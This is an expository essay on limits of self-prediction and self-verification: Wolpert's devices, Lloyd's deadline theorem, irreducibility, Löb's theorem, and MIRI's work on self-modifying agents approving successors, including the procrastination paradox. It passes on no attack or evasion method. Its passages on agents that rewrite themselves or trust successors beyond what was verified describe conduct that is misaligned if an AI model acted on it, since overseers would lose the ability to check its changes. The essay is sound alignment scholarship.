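### Wolpert's inference devices

*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) proves a limit on prediction that holds whatever the laws of nature are. Let U be the set of all histories of the universe that the laws allow. Any fact about the world is then a function on U. For example, Γ(u) might be the weather in Paris at noon tomorrow in history u.

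A device consists of two such functions. Its setup, X(u), is how someone has configured it in history u, including the question they have asked it. Its answer, Y(u), is 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", and each answer occurs in some history. The device can infer Γ if, for every possible value K of Γ, there is a setup x such that Y(u) correctly answers "Is Γ(u) equal to K?" in every history u where X(u) = x.

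Every device fails to infer at least one thing, namely its own answer:

1. Let Γ be Y, and let K be −1. The question is then "Will your answer be 'no'?"
2. The correct reply is "yes" when Y(u) = −1 and "no" when Y(u) = 1. In other words, it is −Y(u).
3. A suitable setup would therefore have to guarantee that Y(u) = −Y(u), which is impossible because Y(u) is 1 or −1.

Ismael uses almost the same question to show that an oracle with a display screen cannot answer everything. Wolpert's proof doesn't depend on how the device arrives at its answer, so it applies even to a device that could solve the halting problem. The proof also allows the device to have perfect information, so the limit doesn't depend on chaos, in which small measurement errors grow until they ruin a forecast. The device's answer doesn't have to come before the event, so the same limit covers devices that observe or remember.

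Under this definition, two devices also cannot both infer each other's answers if their users can choose the setups independently. If one device is asked "Will the other answer 'yes'?" and the other is asked "Will the first answer 'no'?", they cannot both be right, because the first is right only if their answers match and the second only if they differ. Lewis and Richardson's predictor and avoider also cannot both succeed, but the obstacle for them is the amount of calculation.

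This minimal limit is narrow, because the device fails on "Will your answer be 'no'?" but is right about "Will your answer be 'yes'?" whichever answer it gives. Ismael thinks decisions resemble the second question. Someone who decides to go for a walk cannot be mistaken about having decided to, and can use the decision to predict where they will be in an hour. She adds that people could still defy predictions about themselves even if there were a quicker way to find out a decision than to make it, which the physicist Seth Lloyd argues there is not.

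### Sealed predictions

Scott Aaronson has pointed out that a sealed prediction avoids the paradox. A forecaster can write down what someone will do, put the paper in an envelope and open it afterwards. In Takács's example, a forecaster posts a correct prediction of Jacob's vote, and Jacob reads it only after voting. The light-bulb circuit would be just as easy to predict if the computer could keep its choice of button hidden until after noon.

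Scriven's avoider calculates the prediction instead of reading it, so hiding it in an envelope is not enough. The forecaster also needs an advantage that the avoider lacks, such as private data or a much faster computer. Outsiders often have such an advantage. For example, a laboratory that runs a copy of a program on better hardware can record the copy's output before the original finishes, and the original has no access to the record.

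A reasoner that predicts itself is in a worse position than an outside forecaster, because it makes the prediction and is also the one that must not see it. If one part of a program makes the prediction and the designers withhold it from the rest until the program has answered, the prediction might be right every time, provided that no other part can repeat the calculation. The program could not use the prediction to choose that answer, but an engineer could read it immediately and stop the program before it acted.

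## Can a reasoner learn its decision sooner than by making it?

An engineer who reads a program's prediction of itself can stop the program in time only if the prediction comes before the output. The halting theorem is of little help here, because it puts no limit on how long a program may run. Real reasoners have deadlines. If a program that hasn't answered after a million steps counts as having answered "no", anyone can find out its decision by running it for a million steps. The decision is then always computable, but this method takes as long as the program itself. In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) proved that no general method can always find the decision before the deadline.

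### Adding a deadline to the proof

Lloyd's proof adapts the time hierarchy theorem, by which programs can solve more problems if they have enough extra time. Hartmanis and Stearns proved the original version in *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms* (1965), for Turing machines that print endless sequences of 0s and 1s. Let T(n) and U(n) be two limits on the number of steps a machine may take to print its first n digits, such as n² and n⁵. If U grows faster than the square of T, some machine can print within U a sequence that no machine can print within T. It simulates each machine that keeps to T in turn and prints the opposite of one of that machine's digits, so its sequence differs from all of theirs.

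Lloyd does the same with decisions. He numbers all the programs that answer yes/no questions, and all the questions. Program d has T steps to answer question k, where T may grow with the lengths of d and k. Let f(d, k) be d's answer if it arrives in time, and "no" otherwise. These values form a table with a row for each program and a column for each question. Now suppose that some predictor could work out any entry within T steps:

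1. Someone could then write a program that takes a question k, uses the predictor to find f(k, k), and gives the opposite answer, also within T steps.
2. This program answers yes/no questions, so it has a number, g, and a row in the table.
3. Give the program its own number as the question. It answers in time, so its answer is the table's entry, f(g, g). But the program always gives the opposite of what the predictor returns, so its answer is also the opposite of f(g, g).

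That is impossible, so every correct predictor must sometimes take more than T steps.

Lloyd leaves out the steps that program g needs to copy the question and reverse the answer. In the speed-up theorem of their 1965 paper, Hartmanis and Stearns showed how to rebuild a machine so that each tape cell holds two of the old symbols and each new step does the work of two old ones. Repeating this makes the machine faster by any constant factor, so g can make up the time those extra steps take if T is long compared with the question.

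Suppose the deadline is one million steps for every program and question, and a predictor F always answers within 900,000 steps. Let G be the program that copies its input, runs F on the two copies and reverses the result. If copying and reversing take 50,000 steps when the input is G's own text, G finishes within 950,000 steps. G therefore gives the opposite of F's predicted answer before the deadline, so F is wrong. G would still meet the deadline if F took up to 950,000 steps, so a correct F must take more than that on this question.

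F can be right if it takes longer. Suppose it simulates G for a million steps and returns "no" if G has not answered by then. G cannot answer until F has finished, so it misses the deadline, which counts as "no". F's prediction is therefore correct, but it comes after the deadline. The same default was wrong about the counterpredictive program C, because C could wait for the predictor however long it took. Lewis and Richardson's point about competing calculations applies here too, since G can contradict F only if it has time to receive the prediction.

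How much longer F needs depends on how long simulation takes. A simulator has a fixed number of tapes, but the machines it simulates may have more. Hartmanis and Stearns's simulator stored the contents of all those tapes on one tape and swept along it for every simulated step, so simulating T steps took up to a constant times T² steps. A method from 1966 needs only about T log T steps on two tapes, a bound that *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (2025) still relies on. For a million steps, T² is a trillion and T log₂ T is about 20 million. Both figures omit a constant factor that depends on the simulated machine.

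The theorem leaves little room for improvement because, as Aaronson (2013) notes in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, a program that takes n^2.0001 steps on inputs of length n can simulate any program that takes n² steps.

### "Sometimes" or "on average"?

Lloyd summarizes the theorem accurately when he writes that a general method must "sometimes take longer" than the program whose decision it predicts. Elsewhere he writes that predicting people's decisions takes, on average, at least as much computation as making them, and that nobody can take a short cut. His proof shows only that for each predictor there is a question it can't answer in time, not that such questions are common. An average would also depend on how likely each program and question is, which Lloyd doesn't specify.

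One of his own stories suggests that prediction can be easy. At a restaurant in Santa Fe, he would study the menu for a long time and then always order the same half plate of chile rellenos. He felt that anything was possible until he chose, but his wife already knew what he would order. Aaronson once wrote a program that asked people to press the G and H keys in any order. It predicted each key by checking which one had more often followed the same last few letters earlier in the sequence, and it was right about 70% of the time. That accuracy falls well short of knowing the decision, but the program did far less computation than a human brain.

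Lloyd also considers a program that answers questions about its own decisions, and concludes: "It is less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself." That is true of a step-by-step simulation, but a program may have another way to find its answer, and the theorem doesn't rule this out for any particular program.

The stronger reading has spread. *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (Krumm and Müller, 2021) quotes Lloyd's "sometimes" but summarises his argument as showing that prediction "typically" takes longer than the decision. The published version, *Free Agency and Determinism* (Krumm and Müller, 2023), keeps "typically".

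Krumm and Müller themselves object that speed has little to do with free will. They imagine that someone scans the flat of a cook called John one night and simulates it on a computer in a locked safe to predict what he will make for breakfast. A correct prediction would challenge John's belief that he chose freely just as much if the simulation finished after breakfast. They think the important question is whether the simulation had to reproduce John's thoughts to get the answer right.

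### Knowing the answer early

The theorem concerns the number of steps a program takes, not how fast it runs them. A copy of the program on a computer ten times as fast takes the same million steps in a tenth of the time. Aaronson concludes that one agent needs only "a bit more computational power" than another to predict it, so he looks to physics for obstacles, such as a possible limit on how much information a predictor could gather about a brain. A program gains less from consulting a faster copy of itself, because the copy, to be exact, would also need to consult a faster copy of its own.

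Looking up a stored answer is quicker still, but it works only for questions that the program has already answered.

A program's answer may also follow from a fact that makes most of its steps unnecessary. Suppose a program adds the whole numbers from 1 to a million, one at a time, and then reports whether the total is even. The formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the total in three operations: 500,000,500,000, which is even. If the program applied the formula before starting to add, it would have its answer almost a million steps early. Language models might have similar shortcuts to the results of long reasoning, and experiments could test this.

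In a more extreme example from Krumm and Müller, a program takes an input of n symbols, computes the 2ⁿ-th prime number, and halts without output. A simulator that recognises the program can skip the calculation and halt at once. Adding internal states that the program never uses gives infinitely many versions with the same shortcut. So even a simulator that can run every program can skip the steps of some programs.

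One could object that a program that has applied the formula has already made its decision, and that the additions it does afterwards are unnecessary. On this view, nobody can learn a decision before making it, but only because learning it counts as making it. The objection doesn't imply that decisions take a long time.

### Computational irreducibility

Some processes seem to have no shortcut. In his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*, Stephen Wolfram called a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find its outcome is, in effect, to go through all its steps. A planet's orbit, by contrast, is reducible. Krumm and Müller point out that astronomers can use Kepler's laws to predict a gas planet's orbit without tracking its molecules.

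Wolfram's examples are cellular automata, in which a simple rule determines each cell's colour from the colours of nearby cells one step earlier. In Rule 90, which acts on a row of black and white cells, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. If the first row has a single black cell, the rows form Pascal's triangle, with black cells for odd numbers and white cells for even ones. The k-th number in row n, counting from zero, is odd exactly when n, written in binary, has a 1 everywhere that k does. Comparing two numbers of about 20 binary digits therefore gives the colour of a cell in row one million, without computing the earlier rows.

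Rule 30 is hardly more complicated. A cell becomes black if exactly one of two things is true: its left neighbour was black, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour was black. But Wolfram found no comparable short cut for predicting its pattern.

Failing to find a short cut for Rule 30 doesn't prove that it is irreducible, because a proof would have to exclude every program that might compute its cells faster, including programs nobody has thought of. Wolfram "strongly" suspected that human brains were irreducible too, but Krumm and Müller note that he gave no exact definition of irreducibility. Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye later proposed one, under which a function f is irreducible if every efficient machine that computes f(n) must essentially also compute f(1), f(2) and so on up to f(n − 1). It is unclear how many functions meet this definition.

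Krumm and Müller make a stronger conjecture about simulators that can run every program. They suggest that, for a wide variety of programs, such a simulator has to reproduce the program's steps even if it has unlimited time. If so, a reasoner that predicted itself by a fully general method would usually have to contain a running copy of itself. Krumm and Müller could not settle the conjecture, partly because it is hard to define when one machine reproduces another's steps. One could require that an observer be able to work out the program's successive states from the simulator's. But if the observer may do a lot of calculation, even a machine that only counts steps meets this requirement, because the observer can run the program for that number of steps. If the observer may do only simple calculations, a simulator that encrypts its working memory fails the requirement, even though it goes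 through every step.

*Unconditional Time and Space Complexity Lower Bounds for Intersection Non-Emptiness* (2025) observes that few natural problems have a known minimum running time that doesn't depend on unproved assumptions. The problems that do tend to be at least as hard as simulating arbitrary programs up to a time limit, a problem the time hierarchy theorem covers. For any particular reasoner, irreducibility therefore usually remains a conjecture.

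In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported a machine-checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about how long a certain logic problem takes to solve. The time hierarchy theorem still holds because its proof, a diagonal argument, needs no unproved assumption. *A negative answer to the final question in "Les petits cailloux"* (2026) applies the same argument to machines whose basic operations may be beyond any ordinary computer. Even such machines can solve some problems in exponential time that they can't solve in polynomial time.

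### Limited memory

A machine with n bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states. Suppose it sets aside m of those bits, where m is less than n, for a record of its own state. There are only 2ᵐ possible records, which is fewer than the number of states, so some states must share a record. For example, if a machine has 10 bits and uses 6 of them for the record, 64 records have to cover 1,024 states, an average of 16 states each. To distinguish every state, the record would have to fill the whole memory, leaving no room for a program that uses it.

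Kleene's theorem still allows a program to obtain its complete code, because the code stays the same while the rest of the memory changes. A machine can even keep an exact record of its whole memory if it never enters most of its possible states. For example, if the second half of the memory always duplicates the first, the first half is a complete record of both, but the machine has only half as much memory to work with.

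Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, similarly proved that no physical observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) restates the argument. Anything the observer finds out must make a difference to the observer's own state. If two states of the whole system differ only in the part outside the observer, the observer is in the same state in both and cannot tell them apart. At least one such pair always exists. In classical physics, this is because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole system.

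A room contains only a robot and a lamp. The robot can look at the lamp and store "on" in its memory. But the room could also be in a state where the robot's memory contains "on" and the bulb has just failed. Nothing in the robot's memory distinguishes these two states until it looks again. Looking again changes its memory, but the bulb could fail just after that.

Breuer's result holds for classical and quantum systems, whether or not chance affects how they change. It doesn't apply to an observer outside the system.

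Neither limit prevents a reasoner from predicting its answer, because working out an answer can take much less memory than recording a state. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* proves that a machine can reproduce the result of any t-step computation on a multitape Turing machine using memory proportional to √(t log t). For a million steps, that is about 4,500 cells, ignoring the constant factor, while the original computation could use a million or more. But the method saves memory by recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them, so the prediction would arrive even later.

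## Can a reasoner prove that its own reasoning is sound?

A reasoner that cannot predict its outputs may still be able to prove something about all of them, just as a programmer can prove that a chess program will make only legal moves. For a reasoner that works by formal proof, the most useful such fact would be that everything it proves is true. Löb's theorem shows that a consistent formal system with a moderate amount of arithmetic cannot prove this about itself.

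### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal system such as Peano arithmetic. A proof in T is a finite string of symbols, so a number can encode it, and T can prove statements about its own proofs in the form of statements about numbers. Write □A for the statement "T proves A", and A → B for "if A, then B". Three provability conditions hold for □:

- *Necessitation.* If T proves A, then T proves □A. The proof of A is a finite object, and T can carry out the steps of checking it.
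- *Distribution.* T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Anyone who has proofs of A → B and of A can join them into a proof of B, and T can prove that this always works.
- *Introspection.* T proves □A → □□A. This is necessitation again, but as a statement that T itself proves.

To prove its own soundness, T would have to prove, for every statement A, that if T proves A, then A is true (□A → A). By Löb's theorem, T proves □A → A only if T proves A.

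The proof uses a sentence L that amounts to "If this sentence is provable, then X." In symbols, L ↔ (□L → X), where ↔ means that each side implies the other. Gödel showed how to write such sentences in arithmetic, by much the same trick that lets a program obtain its own code. Now suppose that T proves □X → X. T then proves every statement in this table:

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
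| 1 | L ↔ (□L → X) | Construction of L |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → X)) | Line 1, necessitation |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → X) | Line 2, distribution |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □X) | Line 3, distribution |
| 5 | □L → □□L | Introspection |
| 6 | □L → □X | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □X → X | Assumption |
| 8 | □L → X | Lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | L | Lines 1 and 8 |
| 10 | □L | Line 9, necessitation |
| 11 | X | Lines 8 and 10 |

Lines 1 to 6 hold for any X, true or false. They show that a proof of L would give a proof of X. By the assumption, if X is provable, then X is true. So if L is provable, X is true, which is enough to make L true.

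For example, let X be Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Peano arithmetic can prove "if Peano arithmetic proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if it can prove the conjecture itself.

### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

Now let X be the contradiction 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 means that T does not prove 0 = 1, i.e. that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if it also proves 0 = 1. So a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

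Mathematicians can still use a stronger system to prove that T is consistent. For example, the standard axioms of set theory, known as ZFC, prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but they cannot prove that ZFC itself is. A proof of T's consistency within T would be poor evidence anyway, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency.

Adding "T is consistent" to T as an axiom produces a new system, which cannot prove its own consistency either. A system can also have an axiom that asserts the soundness of the whole system, including that axiom, but by Löb's theorem such a system is inconsistent.

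### Knowledge and belief

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, applies the same derivation to logics in which □A means that an agent knows or believes A, rather than that T proves A. Philosophers and game theorists use these logics to describe ideally rational agents.

The most prominent logic of knowledge, S5, satisfies all three provability conditions. It also has an axiom that whatever the agent knows is true, and the agent knows this axiom. If the agent can consider sentences such as L, Löb's theorem implies that it knows every statement, including the false ones. The usual logic of belief, KD45, fails in a similar way. It has an axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction, and the agent believes this axiom, so Löb's theorem implies that the agent does believe a contradiction.

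One could keep these logics and ban self-referring sentences. Ahrenbach objects that people reason about such sentences without difficulty, and that logicians often add one to these logics to define common knowledge: "A is true, and everybody knows this sentence."

Ahrenbach proposes two "Löb-safe" logics with relaxed axioms. For knowledge, he relaxes introspection, so the agent may know something without knowing that it knows it. He has few alternatives, because distribution and necessitation are part of every normal modal logic, including S5 and KD45, and he is not prepared to say that someone can know a falsehood. Knowledge without introspection is believable for people, but it doesn't help someone designing an agent that relies on proofs in ordinary arithmetic. The designer can't drop introspection there, because it is a theorem for such proofs.

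### An agent that must approve its successor

Löb's theorem became a problem for artificial intelligence when researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) considered programs that build improved versions of themselves. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which then do the same, repeating the pattern like tiles on a floor. They called the difficulty they encountered the "Löbian obstacle".

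Fallenstein and Soares (2014) give a simple version in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. An agent has a default action, such as doing nothing, and a clever but not fully trusted component that suggests alternatives. Each suggestion must come with a proof in T that its expected utility (its average value, weighted by probability) is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action if the proof is valid, or the default if it isn't. The design closely resembles the Gödel machine, a proposed program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the change is worthwhile.

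For example, suppose the agent controls a power station, and its default is to leave the settings alone. The suggestion is to replace the agent with a copy that follows the same rule but searches for proofs faster. The agent would reason as follows:

1. The new controller's code shows that it will either leave the settings alone or take an action that T proves to be at least as good.
2. If it leaves the settings alone, the result is as good as the default.
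3. If T proves that its action is at least as good as the default, then the action really is at least as good.

The agent can prove the statements in steps 1 and 2, but step 3 has the form □A → A. By Löb's theorem, T can prove step 3 for every possible action only if it proves that every possible action is at least as good as the default. That would mean that even shutting off the cooling pumps is no worse than leaving the settings alone. A sensible T doesn't prove this, so the agent has to reject the faster copy. In this model, the agent also has to justify keeping its own code for the next step, and the same argument fails there too.

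The agent could avoid step 3 if it knew exactly what the new controller would do, since it could then evaluate each action itself. But the new controller is useful because it will find actions that the old one could not, in response to readings that nobody has taken yet. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require an agent to be able to approve a successor without predicting its particular actions. They named this requirement after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued that nobody can foresee exactly what a much more intelligent mind will do. *Seeking Collaborators* points out that it is easy to trust someone whose every action you can anticipate. MIRI's *New report* (2015) presents reliable reasoning about one's future versions as part of ensuring that AI systems still serve human interests after improving themselves beyond human intelligence.

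Trusting a successor too readily also causes problems. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is that someone press a certain button, no matter when. It can press the button now or do nothing and face the same choice a moment later. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have proved that the button will get pressed anyway. Either way the goal is met, so it waits. Its later self reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

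An agent that reasons in ZFC presses the button immediately, because it cannot prove that its later self's proofs are reliable and so cannot justify waiting. Here the Löbian obstacle prevents a mistake. Any way around the obstacle must avoid reintroducing the paradox.

### Chains of successors

An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Let T₀ be ZFC, let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ extend T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can prove step 3 for a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven replacements, the agent uses T₀ and can't approve another in this way. Starting with a stronger system allows more replacements, but still only finitely many. Even if the first agent's system implied the soundness of every Tₙ, its successor would have to use a particular one, such as T₁₀₀₀, and only a thousand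 replacements would be left.

Each successor can also prove less than the one before, and Goodstein sequences give an example of what is lost. A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. The first step replaces every 2 with a 3 and subtracts 1, the second replaces every 3 with a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. Starting from 4, which is 2², the sequence goes 4, 26, 41, 60 and keeps growing for an enormous number of steps, but every Goodstein sequence ends at 0. Peano arithmetic can prove this for any particular starting number, and can even prove that it has such a proof for each number, but it cannot prove the general statement. A system with the added axiom that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true can infer the general statement from the existence of those proofs.

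A simple version of the chain fails if it runs upwards, so that each Tₙ implies the soundness of the next system, Tₙ₊₁, but not its own. Adding 1 to every index in a T₀ proof turns it into a T₁ proof, and T₀ can prove this. From "T₀ proves A", T₀ could therefore infer that T₁ proves A, and hence that A is true. T₀ would then prove its own soundness, so it would be inconsistent.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repaired the chain by adding a condition. The axioms of Tₙ now imply that whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true, provided that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory. An agent can check the condition for any particular n by calculation, so every agent can approve its successor. But T₀ cannot prove that the condition holds for every n, so it cannot shift the indices. T₀ also proves that a contradiction would follow if the condition always held. It therefore proves that some n encodes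 a proof of a contradiction in set theory, which almost every mathematician believes to be false.

In another of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's constructions, all the agents use the same system, which contains a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number. If κ is greater than 0, whatever the system proves about κ is true of κ − 1. When a successor proves that an action is safe for κ steps, its predecessor can conclude that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps. Since κ could be arbitrarily large, people studying the system from outside can conclude that the agents stay safe indefinitely. However, it is hard to say what κ would mean to the agents themselves. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff say that their methods only partially address the underlying puzzles.

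Fallenstein and Soares describe a later upward chain in which every system proves only true statements. The agents can keep replacing themselves for ever, but each can rely on its successor's proofs only for statements that something holds at every time t, where a computer could check any particular t. "Up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world" is an example, if the environment is computable. The restriction excludes "Someone will eventually press the button", which is the kind of promise on which the procrastination paradox relies.

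It may seem that "this action is at least as good as the default" is also excluded, because it compares rewards over an infinite future. Fallenstein and Soares solve this by discounting. Suppose that the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and that the reward at step t counts for γₜ, where the γₜ have a finite sum. Let uₜ be the rewards from the suggested action and vₜ those from the default. The suggested action is at least as good exactly when, for all times s and r,

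(γ₀u₀ + … + γₛuₛ) + (γₛ₊₁ + γₛ₊₂ + …) ≥ γ₀v₀ + … + γᵣvᵣ.

The left side is what the action has yielded by time s plus the most it could still yield. If γₜ is 1/2ᵗ, all the steps after step 10 together can add less than a thousandth. A computer can check the inequality for any given s and r, so the statement has the required form.

### Acting without a proof of truth

The agent might not need to prove that its successor's conclusions are true if its designers let it act on a weaker condition. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, imagines a machine that reasons in a system S and may act once it has proved a statement A. It builds an assistant to search for proofs in S. When the assistant reports a proof of A, the machine learns that A is provable in S (□A) but cannot infer A. It has to check the proof line by line, although it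 already knows the check will succeed, and this could be impossible if the proof is astronomically long.

Weaver shows that it is not enough for the designers to let the machine act on □A as well as on A. The machine might prove "A or □A" without being able to prove either part. Or it might need to prove a statement about every number and manage to prove only that it has a proof for each number, as with Goodstein sequences.

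No consistent system S containing Peano arithmetic can always infer "A(n) is true for every n" from "A(n) is provable in S for every n". Weaver's counterexample takes A(n) to be "n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in S". S can prove that every instance is provable, because either n does not encode such a proof, which a calculation shows, or it does, in which case S is inconsistent and proves everything. So if S could always infer the general statement, it could prove its own consistency.

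A more generous rule would count an action as acceptable if it is either safe or provably acceptable. This rule fails because, by definition, a provably acceptable action is acceptable, so Löb's theorem implies that the system proves every action acceptable, whether or not it is safe. For the same reason, a sentence that expresses its own provability is provable, which answers Henkin's original question.

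Weaver's own solution is to add a predicate, "assertible", for statements that have a perfect rational justification. His axioms include a principle he calls capture, that A implies that A is assertible. Under his axioms, a general statement is also assertible if each of its instances is. He leaves out the reverse of capture, that whatever is assertible is true. The logic is intuitionistic, which here means that one cannot assume that every statement is either assertible or not.

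The resulting system can prove that all its theorems are assertible. It has an axiom that its other axioms are assertible, and capture applies to that axiom too. The system can then prove, line by line, that every step of a proof preserves assertibility. It can also prove that its own consistency is assertible, but not that it is consistent.

This resolves the machine's difficulties if the designers let it act whenever it proves that A is assertible. The machine can derive "A is assertible" from "A or □A". If A holds, this follows by capture, and if □A holds, it follows because every theorem is assertible. If the machine has proved that each instance of a general statement is provable, it can conclude that the general statement is assertible. Weaver also proves that if the arithmetical axioms of S are true, the enlarged system never proves a false statement of arithmetic or proves that such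 a statement is assertible. So designers who believe those axioms can safely let the machine act on assertible statements of arithmetic. The machine still can't prove that what is assertible is true, because if it could, the sentence "This sentence is not assertible" would lead to a contradiction.

### An agent with no reason to change itself

An agent could judge its successor by expected utility instead of asking for a proof. Löb's theorem does not apply to reasoning with probabilities in the same way. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that an agent's properties *tile* if the agent is not motivated to change them. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to take the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face.

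One version of this theory chooses the responses to all possible observations at once. It is easy to prove that such an agent has no reason to modify itself, provided that the world rewards it only for what it does. But the agent has already worked out all its future actions, so the result violates Vinge's principle. A more realistic version chooses a response only to the current observation. Demski and colleagues prove that this agent never strictly prefers an action that modifies itself, under five assumptions:

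- *Limited self-modification.* A modification changes the response to exactly one other observation, and does not force further modifications.
- *Fine-grained fairness.* Modifying itself to take a certain action later is worth exactly as much as pretending to do so and then taking that action by choice.
- *Faith in joint argmax.* If the agent leaves a later action to the rule that picks the best combination of actions, it expects to do at least as well as with the best combination it could specify now.
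- *Action coordination.* The agent is certain that the later action it will choose by itself is also part of the best combination.
- *Knowledge of the decision procedure.* The agent is certain that it will choose its later action by maximising expected utility.

Suppose a robot could rewire itself today so that it turns left tomorrow. By fairness, this is worth the same as pretending to rewire itself and then choosing to turn left. That is worth no more than the best combination of an action today that leaves its wiring alone and some definite action tomorrow. Because the robot has faith in its rule, it expects to do at least as well if it leaves tomorrow's choice to the rule. By the last two assumptions, it will follow the rule. So rewiring is worth no more than the best action that leaves the wiring alone.

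The coordination assumption excludes cases like this. An agent presses a red or a green button on two occasions, and gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, pressing red looks better each time, and it ends up with $5. It would do better to rewire itself to always press green.

Demski and colleagues consider faith in joint argmax a weakness of the proof. The agent doesn't have to know its next move, but it must either know or overestimate how good that move will be. They describe this requirement as almost a violation of Vinge's principle. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* allows some error. If the agent underestimates the value of its later choice by at most ε, no modification looks better by more than ε. For the agent to be stable in the long run, this error must shrink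 towards zero for every available modification as the agent learns, and the result doesn't guarantee that it will.

This theorem also covers a different case from the original problem, in which the power station's controller had a good reason to replace itself with a faster copy but could not justify doing so. The theorem's agent gains nothing by changing itself, partly because it can already calculate the expected utility of any action. The theorem gives little help to an agent that needs a better successor because its own calculations are limited.

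### The objection from ordinary programming

Some critics of this line of research doubt that the Löbian obstacle will matter in practice. Despite Rice's theorem, programmers routinely prove useful facts about particular programs. The critics suggest that an AI system could likewise require a safety proof for every proposed change to its code. It would reject some changes that are safe but not provably safe, which seems a small loss.

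Defenders of the research reply that they started with this plan, and that it runs into difficulty when the new code will itself accept any later change that arrives with a valid proof. An agent may well be able to prove that code with a fixed job is safe. But to prove that code which accepts changes is safe, the agent must show that every change the code accepts will be safe, which requires showing that the proof system is sound. This makes the new code hard to prove safe even if nothing is wrong with it.

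The reply is correct about agents that must justify their whole method of approving changes, but many systems won't need to. Engineers can keep the proof checker fixed, verify it themselves in a stronger formal system, and let the AI change everything else. The AI then never has to prove the checker sound, but it also can't replace it. Fallenstein and Soares admit that agents which reason about the world purely by formal logic are unrealistic. They study such agents because they expect self-improving systems to use formal proof when they need very high confidence in a claim about their successors' code.

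### Accurate, trusted and human-level

An outsider can assume that a system is sound even though the system cannot prove it. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025)*, this difference becomes a limit on AI systems. The paper defines three properties of a system that may answer a question or abstain:

- The system is *accurate* if every answer it gives is correct.
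- A group of people *trust* it if they all assume that it is accurate.
- It has *human-level reasoning* if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, it has some chance of solving that problem too.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system has all three properties. Let A be an AI system that judges whether programs are "well-behaved", meaning that they halt on every input. In the simplest case, A always stops and uses no randomness. Consider this program, which obtains its own code and asks A about it:

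```
godel_program:
    if A(godel_program) = "well-behaved":
        loop forever
    else:
        return 0
```

If A answers "well-behaved", the program loops for ever and A is wrong. An accurate A therefore never gives that answer, so the program returns 0 and is well-behaved. Anyone who trusts A can use this proof to conclude that the program is well-behaved, even though A can never give that answer.

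A more elaborate program removes the assumption that A always stops. It takes as input a program P and a record of A's working, and checks whether the record is a genuine run in which A concludes that P is well-behaved. If so, it runs P on the same input and returns a different output from P's. Otherwise it returns 0. Because it checks a finished record instead of running A, it always halts if A is accurate. But if A ever called this program well-behaved, the program could be given its own code and the record of that answer as input. Its output would then have to differ from itself, which is impossible.

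The people who trust A have an advantage because they assume that whatever A says is true, which A cannot in general prove about itself. Another program that made this assumption could give the same proof, so the advantage isn't specifically human. If the assumption is false, the proof may lead to a false conclusion. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that human reasoning is superior in general. They distinguish their result from the argument of the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose that Gödel's theorem shows human minds are more than machines. A central objection to that argument is that humans can't be certain their own reasoning is sound either.

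Retraining A to handle this program doesn't help, for the same reason that patching a predictor doesn't. Time limits don't remove the problem either. For any limit of N steps, there is a program that does not halt within N steps. People who trust A can prove this in a few lines, but A cannot report it in fewer than about N steps, because the program halts soon after A does.

Panigrahy and Sharan also relax the requirement that A never be wrong. Suppose that A always stops and may answer at random. If A says "halts" with a probability above zero, the program's true probability of halting must be within 0.25 of that probability. The same standard applies to "does not halt". There is still a program that halts with a probability of at least 99%, but on which A must always abstain. This program estimates how often A says "halts" about it, and then tends to do the opposite.

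The definition of human-level reasoning is unusually strict, since a system fails it by leaving a single problem unsolved. A system could solve every problem that mathematicians and engineers care about and still fail on a program written to call it. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that such a system may solve a vast number of interesting problems. They add, more speculatively, that programs which call an AI system and depend on its answer may become less far-fetched as these systems do more general work.

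## Can a machine know which program it is?

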